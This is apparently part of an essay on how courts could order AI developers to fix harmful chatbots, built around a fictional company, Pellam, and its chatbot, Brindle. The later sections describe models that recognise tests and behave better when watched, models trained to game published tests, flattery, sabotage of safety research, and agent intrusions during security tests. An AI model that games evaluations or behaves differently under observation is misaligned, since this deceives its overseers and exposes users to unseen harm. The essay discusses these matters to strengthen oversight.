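OpenAI could have prevented the GPT-4o episode by delaying the update. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the test and trial results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

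The developer then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when they are hard to measure. It also planned to add tests for flattery and, for some updates, an extra trial phase with volunteers. A court could make promises like these binding within a few weeks, because they concern how staff make decisions and require no new technology.

Testing before release will still miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 test conversations have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A staged rollout helps by giving the new model to a small group of users first, while staff watch closely and can stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI described doing this with a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff noticed unwanted behaviour that its tests had not covered.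 OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

The first users of a new model face more of the risk, so a developer should not release it to children first. Compulsory delays can also hold back improvements. If every change needed two weeks of trials, OpenAI could not have edited its system prompt on a Sunday night. An order should therefore let a developer make urgent repairs first and test them afterwards.

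### The organisation

A test is of little use if the people who run it cannot stop a release. After the GPT-4o episode, a court might have given the expert testers a veto over releases, or required a named executive to explain in writing why the testers' doubts did not justify delaying one.

Chapman and colleagues recommend that a court make the company appoint a senior compliance officer with authority across its departments. They would also look at what employees earn bonuses for. Settlements with the drug companies Janssen, Teva, Allergan and Mallinckrodt ended incentives for selling more opioids. The equivalent at a chatbot company would be to stop rewarding product teams for increasing the time people spend talking to the chatbot.

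Chapman and colleagues also want orders to set response times for user reports and specify who handles the most serious ones. They cite a Reuters investigation suggesting that Meta had acted on just 4% of the roughly 100,000 valid fraud reports that Facebook and Instagram users sent it each week. Orders should do the same for warnings from employees, such as the one OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack.

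A company can fill a new post or change a bonus scheme within weeks, but staff may take much longer to believe that they can delay a launch without damaging their careers. Chapman and colleagues accept that rules of this kind can turn into box-ticking, especially in technology companies where a few executives hold most of the power. They do not recommend compulsory staff training in general, because it has not been shown to improve how companies design their products, even though it has been a standard part of American privacy settlements.

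Some companies have also stopped studying the harm their products do, because a claimant's lawyers could use the results. If a court ordered a company to do this research, the company could no longer reduce its legal risk by avoiding it.

### Published weights and successor models

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. It also cannot add a filter to them, because a filter is part of the product built around the model, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to use one. If the developer publishes a corrected version, anyone can keep using the old one or reverse the correction with a little extra training.

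A court can still reduce the harm by ordering the developer to take down its own download page, ask other hosting sites to do the same, and warn the businesses it knows are using the model. It can also require the developer to test its next model more thoroughly before publishing the weights. This is probably the most useful term, because the developer can still decide not to publish.

Models that a company hosts itself pose the opposite problem, because they change often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. By May 2026, the default model in ChatGPT was GPT-5.5 Instant. An order tied to one version would no longer apply once the company replaced that version, and the forbidden behaviour could return in the next one.

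*SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage to safety training can build up over successive rounds of training on different subjects, though existing defences deal with only one round. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility, in which researchers deliberately trained a small model to behave safely until someone updated it. A single harmless update made it much less safe, and it stayed that way after hundreds more. Nobody has suggested that a developer would do this on purpose, but the experiment shows that good results from questioning one version cannot guarantee how the next will behave.

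An order that covers whatever model a product uses has to require new tests after each change and define what counts as a change. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", so the definition should include a new system prompt or a weaker filter as well as a new model. Otherwise a developer could pass its tests with a strict filter and then relax it without retesting.

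### A model order

Suppose a 16-year-old girl dies by suicide after three months of conversations with Brindle, a chatbot built and run by a fictional company, Pellam. She had registered with an adult's date of birth. At first Brindle gave her a helpline number, but after an update in March it began to agree that nothing would get better. Pellam's filter flagged 40 of her messages and sent them to a queue that nobody checked at weekends. Two testers had complained that the updated model agreed with everything they said, but the head of product released it anyway. Pellam has also published the weights of a smaller model, Brindle Mini, trained on the same user ratings.

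A court using Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme finds that Brindle materially contributed to the girl's death. It appoints a monitor, deals with compensation separately and issues a three-year order.

| Term | Deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep a secure copy of the March model, its test results and the girl's conversations. | Immediately | Repairs could otherwise destroy the evidence. |
| 2. Put back the version used before March, if it passes Pellam's existing safety tests. If it fails, suspend open-ended conversations. | 3 days | Returning to an earlier version is the fastest way to change the model, and OpenAI did it in about 24 hours. |
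| 3. Have a trained person read the most urgent alerts within 30 minutes, at any hour. Until then, move the conversation to a more cautious model. | 14 days | The filter found the danger, but nobody read its warnings. Reading every alert so quickly would take too many staff. |
| 4. Treat users as under 18 unless there is good evidence that they are adults, and offer at least two ways to prove it. | 120 days | A date of birth typed by the user is not good evidence. OpenAI needed about four months to introduce age estimation. |
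| 5. For under-18s, stop using memories to make Brindle more personal, but keep short, temporary notes about signs of danger. | 30 days | Memory can deepen a child's attachment, but it can also reveal a growing risk. |
| 6. Train Brindle not to endorse hopelessness, including in long conversations. It must reach a success rate that the court sets after hearing from clinicians. | 90 days | Post-training can make the behaviour much rarer but cannot eliminate it. |
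| 7. Apply terms 3 to 6 to every later model and to any similar chatbot that Pellam offers. Repeat the tests before each change to the model, its instructions or its safeguards. Test urgent repairs within 3 days of making them. | As each term takes effect | A later update could undo the repair. |
| 8. Release each new model to 1% of adult users for two weeks first. Let the head of safety stop any release, unless the board overrules the decision in writing and sends the monitor a copy. | 30 days | The testers noticed the problem but had no power to act on it. |
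| 9. Stop distributing Brindle Mini, and warn hosting sites and known business users. Publish no further weights until the new model passes the tests in term 6. | 7 days | Pellam cannot recall existing copies, but it can stop adding to them. |
| 10. Have an independent lawyer report on who dismissed the testers' complaint and who left the queue unstaffed, and tell the court what discipline followed. End bonuses for increasing the time people spend on Brindle. | 90 days | A new model would not correct the decisions that put this one in front of a child. |

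If Pellam misses a deadline without first asking for more time, it commits the second-stage offence. The terms about staffing, releases and preserving evidence would be the easiest to enforce. Term 6 is the hardest, because Pellam might work diligently for 90 days and still fall short. The court would then have to decide whether the failure was reasonable.

The order does not require Pellam to delete the March model, because nobody has shown that the company had no right to its data. It also does not require Pellam to make Brindle unlearn anything, because Brindle did the damage by agreeing, which took no specialised knowledge.

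Much of this order resembles *Designing Technology Remedies*, which Tech Justice Law wrote with the Knight-Georgetown Institute and a research centre at the University of Southern California. The three organisations reviewed nearly 100 earlier orders and settlements and consulted more than 60 people working on such cases. The guide is not neutral about whether courts should intervene, since Tech Justice Law represents people suing chatbot companies and announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026 (Tech Justice Law, 2026). But the guide openly identifies which remedies have worked badly.

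Chapman and colleagues sort their recommendations into preventing harm, giving users tools to deal with it, and changing how the company is governed. They would go further than the Pellam order. Children would get a version without human-like features by default, and the company would have to publish internal documents from the case and give independent researchers access to data. They also recommend banning advertising aimed at individual children and giving users a right to take their data elsewhere. Publishing the documents could help other families and regulators, and a court might well order it. Advertising and moving data had nothing to do with this death, so the terms on them would be hard to justify.

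One of their proposals is that companies run "universal holdout" experiments, in which some users go without design changes for at least a year so that researchers can compare them with everyone else. This is a good way to find out whether a chatbot's design harms people over time. But after a death, the court should not let Pellam withhold a safety repair from anyone for the sake of a comparison.

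The Pellam order is stricter about responsibility than the remedies that Chapman and colleagues recommend, none of which requires a company to identify or discipline the people who made the fatal decisions. Their recommendations also do not cover published weights. They include parental controls that keep working as products change and audits that follow the company's development schedule, but they do not require each new model to pass the same tests as the one it replaces.

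The guide also leaves deadlines to the court, because it has to suit many kinds of case. Deciding such details later can weaken an order. A settlement between Meta and a group of American states has created binding protections for young people on Facebook and Instagram, but important decisions about how to carry out and evaluate them are still to come, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design*.

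## How could a court tell whether an AI developer had obeyed?

To convict a company of disobeying a remediation order, a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company did not do what the order required. At Calder, the monitor could prove this by interrupting a light beam and watching the press keep moving. A breach would be harder to prove against Pellam, the fictional developer whose chatbot, Brindle, contributed to a girl's death. Brindle might respond well to a message a thousand times and badly the next time, and a monitor can try only a tiny fraction of what users might type. Whether a prosecutor can prove a breach therefore depends heavily on how the court words the order.

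### Results, processes and reasonable efforts

An order can require a result, a process or reasonable efforts. The table applies each standard to Pellam.

| Standard | What the order might require | What the prosecutor would have to prove | How Pellam could comply without making Brindle safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Harmful answers in fewer than 0.1% of conversations about suicide | The true rate was 0.1% or higher, although nobody can observe it directly. | Interpret "harmful" very narrowly |
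| Process | A specified test before every release, with the results sent to the monitor | Pellam released a version without running the test or sending the results. | Run the test and ignore a bad score |
| Reasonable efforts | All reasonable steps to stop Brindle endorsing hopelessness | A reasonable developer would have done something that Pellam did not do. | Hire experts to defend weak measures |

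A reasonable-efforts standard is the fairest for a company that works hard on a problem nobody has solved, and it lets the company change its methods as the technology improves. But it recreates the difficulty at the P&O trial, where prosecutors could not find witnesses to say that normal practice was inadequate. British safety law partly solves this by placing the burden of proof on the defendant. Many duties under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 require what is "reasonably practicable", and a defendant has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A legislature could place the same burden on a developer charged with the second-stage offence, although Pellam would still not know in advance how much effort was enough.

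Proving that a developer followed a required process is much easier than proving that it achieved a required outcome, because a court can check whether the test results exist. But a developer can follow the process and still leave the danger in place. Tesla delivered its Autopilot update to almost 99% of the recalled cars, and the regulator still doubted that the update worked.

The best solution is probably to combine a process with a result. The court could forbid Pellam to offer any version of Brindle to the public until that version has passed a specified test with a fixed pass mark. To check compliance, the prosecutor would then need only the release date and the score. This also helps when a company works diligently for 90 days and still misses its target. Pellam may not know how to reach a given failure rate by a given day, but it can always withhold a chatbot that has failed the test.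 People who rely on Brindle could lose it for months, however, so the court should hear evidence about what is achievable before it sets the pass mark.

### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose the monitor runs 3,000 independent test conversations about suicide and Brindle gives no harmful answers. If Brindle's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. When p is 0.1%, that chance is about 5%, so the monitor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of conversations gives approximately this 95% limit.

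A rate of 0.1% can still mean a lot of harm. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent. If a chatbot has a million such conversations a week, then even after 3,000 clean tests, the number of harmful answers could be anywhere from zero to about 1,000 a week. To lower that upper limit to ten a week, the monitor would need 300,000 clean tests.

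A prosecutor must instead prove that the failure rate is too high. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would fail three times in 3,000 conversations on average, but by chance it would fail six or more times in about 8% of such tests. Six failures are therefore not convincing proof that Pellam broke a 0.1% limit. If the court wanted less than a 1% chance that a model at the limit would fail that often, the prosecutor would need at least nine failures. With one to eight failures, Pellam could not show with 95% confidence that it had met the limit, and the prosecutor could not show to the stricter 1% standard that Pellam had broken it.

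A fixed pass mark avoids this dispute, because Pellam would have to achieve a score rather than an unobservable failure rate. The court should still choose the test carefully. The table shows how often models with different true failure rates would pass two possible tests.

| Test | True rate of 0.1% | True rate of 0.05% | True rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no failures allowed | 5% pass | 22% pass | 55% pass |
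| 30,000 conversations, up to 20 failures allowed | 4% pass | 92% pass | Almost all pass |

Both tests are about equally good at rejecting a model at the limit, but the shorter one also rejects most models that are twice as safe as they need to be, and Pellam could fairly complain. The longer one costs more, mainly because people have to check the marking. If the marking software wrongly classed 1% of good answers as harmful, it would report about 300 false failures in 30,000 conversations. Clinicians should therefore read every answer the software marks as harmful, along with a sample of the rest. They will sometimes disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did, so the order should include written criteria and let a majority of three clinicians decide.

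Pellam could also repeat the test until the model passed by chance. A model at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the shorter test, so it would probably pass at least once in 14 attempts with fresh conversations. The order should require Pellam to report every attempt and to change the model before trying again.

In OpenAI's October 2025 test on self-harm and suicide, its score rose from 77% to 91%. The test used more than 1,000 conversations, so the margin of error is about two percentage points and chance cannot explain the rise. But those conversations were unusually difficult, so the result does not give a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI's 2026 figures are less useful to a court because they give only relative improvements. A court order should require the developer to report how many conversations it tested, how it chose them and how many failures it found.

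### Why real use may be worse than the tests

The calculation assumes that the 3,000 conversations are independent. Suppose the monitor wrote only 100 scripts and ran each one 30 times. If Brindle handles each script the same way every time, the monitor has done only 100 tests. With no failures, the monitor could conclude only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 3%, which would allow up to 30,000 in a million conversations.

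Test conversations may also differ from real ones. A tester might write a clear message about suicide, while a teenager might use slang, make jokes or mention it once in three months of talking about school. If the monitor tests the model directly, the tests may leave out the system prompt, the user's saved memories and the filters, all of which affect what a user sees. The monitor should therefore test the finished product through ordinary accounts, some of them with long histories.

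Pellam could also train Brindle on the test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, describes a similar problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game published tests of whether they follow human intentions. The monitor can make training on the test harder by writing new conversations for each test and keeping them secret until Pellam has submitted the version it wants to release.

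The best check on the tests is to read some real conversations, with the users' names removed. If reviewers spend five minutes on each of 3,000 conversations a week, that takes 250 hours, or about seven full-time staff. Pellam's filter has to find the relevant conversations first, and the ones it misses may be the most dangerous, because they triggered no safeguard. The monitor should therefore also read some conversations that the filter did not flag, although most will be about homework or recipes. Users may dislike having a stranger read their messages, even without their names, so the court should limit how many the monitor reads and how long anyone keeps them.

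### Models that suspect a test

Recent AI models often identify a situation as a possible test, and some mention this in their written reasoning. A model may behave more carefully when it does so, which weakens the evidence from tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during tests but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's staff designed the software to cheat, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it.

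Suppose Brindle gives a harmful answer in 0.4% of conversations about suicide, but never when it recognises a test. If it could not recognise tests, its chance of passing 3,000 test conversations without a failure would be less than one in 100,000. If it recognised 80% of them, only 600 would show how it behaves in real use, and its chance of a perfect score would rise to 9%. It would still give 4,000 harmful answers in every million real conversations about suicide.

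The UK's AI Security Institute has started to measure how well, and how readily, models can tell a test from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which gave four models simulated work as research assistants at a leading AI developer to find out whether they would sabotage safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model can change its behaviour without writing down why, so counting the times it mentions a test gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one.

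Tests built from real conversations are harder to recognise than invented ones. The monitor can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in the real conversations that reviewers read. If Brindle does much worse in real use, the court should stop relying on the test until the monitor has improved it. But a difference does not prove that Pellam cheated, since the test may have been too easy.

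### Who could be the monitor?

Few people have the skills to run these checks, and many of them work for AI developers. Two developers have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so a court would have some experienced candidates.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require them to remove confidential information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for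 publication to be delayed.

Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and will pay it directly. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture is also the largest customer for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic said that money from a shared fund or a government would be better, but that neither source exists. A court should not appoint an evaluator that sells its services to the developer and depends on the developer's product, because both give it a reason not to upset the developer.

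METR is more financially independent. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates* in August 2026, so it could probably withstand losing a developer's goodwill.

The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

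The argument about authority is right if the arrangement is voluntary, but a court order would change the arrangement. Pellam could not dismiss a monitor a judge had appointed, and could commit an offence by refusing access. Social ties are harder to deal with because the field is small. The court could ask candidates to declare their ties and choose people with no close friends at Pellam, even if those people knew a little less about its models.

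| Candidate | Access | Publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions. | METR's donors, though it uses AI companies' models for free |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No agreed standard yet | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays. | METR takes no money from AI companies; the other groups' funding may differ. |
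| A monitor appointed by a court | Whatever the order specifies | The judge gets the full report and decides what the public can read. | The company, at a rate the court sets |

The court should choose the monitor itself. Monitor selection was one of the issues when a judge rejected Boeing's plea deal. The court should also make the company pay the court rather than the monitor, so that the monitor does not have to negotiate fees with the company it is checking.

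### What outsiders have managed to establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what a monitor could find out. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The three researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before METR received its new access, and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

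Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that the public version left out, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have believed.

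A criminal court could not convict anyone on a judgment like "probably low". Better access does not always produce a clear answer either. METR looked more closely at whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If experts with access to extensive private data cannot tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold, a prosecutor has little hope of proving it beyond reasonable doubt.

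METR has done better with narrower questions. METR (2026) checked an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In October 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. Likewise, a monitor at Pellam could much more easily establish how many people were reading alerts on a Saturday night, or whether a version passed its test, than whether Brindle was safe.

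Confidentiality is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment about the redacted evidence. A judge can see the full evidence, because a monitor can file it with the court confidentially. At a criminal trial, the jury would also need to see the evidence that proved the charge, and the judge could close the courtroom for the parts that contain real secrets. This will rarely be necessary if the charge is that Pellam missed a test.

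### Making a company investigate itself

The order also requires a report on who dismissed the testers' complaint about Brindle and who left its alerts unread. Pellam's lawyers may advise the company to disclose as little as possible, and its employees may have good reasons to say nothing.

Legal privilege lets clients keep their conversations with lawyers secret, so that they can get honest advice. In 1981, the US Supreme Court held in a case about the drug company Upjohn that privilege can cover what employees at any level tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. English law protects fewer employees' conversations. But in 2018, the Court of Appeal let the mining company ENRC withhold its lawyers' interview notes from the Serious Fraud Office, because ENRC had reasonably expected a prosecution when the notes were written. An AI developer that has just learned of a death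 would probably expect a prosecution too.

Privilege protects what a company and its lawyers say to each other, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. Pellam cannot hide its release records by emailing them to a lawyer, and a prosecutor can ask the head of product the same questions that the company's lawyers asked. But collecting the evidence a second time could take months. The simplest solution is for the lawyer who writes the report to work for the court and to tell people before interviewing them that the judge will read the results. Pellam could still get private advice from its own lawyers. An order that made it hand over that advice would discourage it from asking whether its plans were legal.

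Employees have a separate right not to incriminate themselves. An American company can usually dismiss someone who refuses to answer its questions, because the constitutional right to silence restrains only the government. But the right can also apply when the company is doing the government's work. In 2019, federal judge Colleen McMahon found that prosecutors had in effect outsourced their investigation of Deutsche Bank to the bank itself. A trader, Gavin Black, would have lost his job for refusing to talk to the bank's lawyers, so the judge treated his answers as compelled by the government. She let his conviction stand because the prosecutors had not used those answers against him, but an appeals court later overturned it for a different reason.

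An investigation under a court order would be even more clearly the state's work. Pellam's head of product could therefore argue that prosecutors must not use anything he said under threat of dismissal. British safety law already lets an inspector require a person to answer questions, but bars prosecutors from using the answers against that person. A remediation statute could copy this rule and still allow prosecutors to use the answers against Pellam itself.

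This protection may rule out a later case against the individual. Oliver North, a White House aide, gave Congress compelled testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeal court set aside his convictions in 1990, partly because his televised answers might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. If prosecutors at Pellam think that someone committed a serious crime, they should collect their evidence before the company's interviews begin, or ask the court to leave that person out.

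The company's own right to silence varies more by jurisdiction. American companies have no such right under the Fifth Amendment, while English companies can claim it unless a statute removes it. Under EU competition law, a company must supply facts and documents but cannot be forced to admit a breach. A court should therefore order Pellam to state what happened and who made each decision, and should itself decide whether anyone was at fault.

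The hardest problem is that Pellam may prefer not to know about harmful answers, like the companies that stopped studying the harm their products do. It could run fewer tests, keep shorter records and leave suspicious conversations unread, which would leave prosecutors with less evidence. The court can prevent some of this by specifying which records Pellam must keep and by counting a missing test result as a failed test. It should also promise that Pellam will not face a penalty for a harmful answer that it finds itself, reports promptly and corrects.

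A company can miss incidents even when it is looking for them. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records from its security tests and found three intrusions. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed a set of records. Its staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. A court should therefore make Pellam hand over its underlying records as well as its conclusions, because staff who have to prepare evidence for an outsider may notice what their own search missed.
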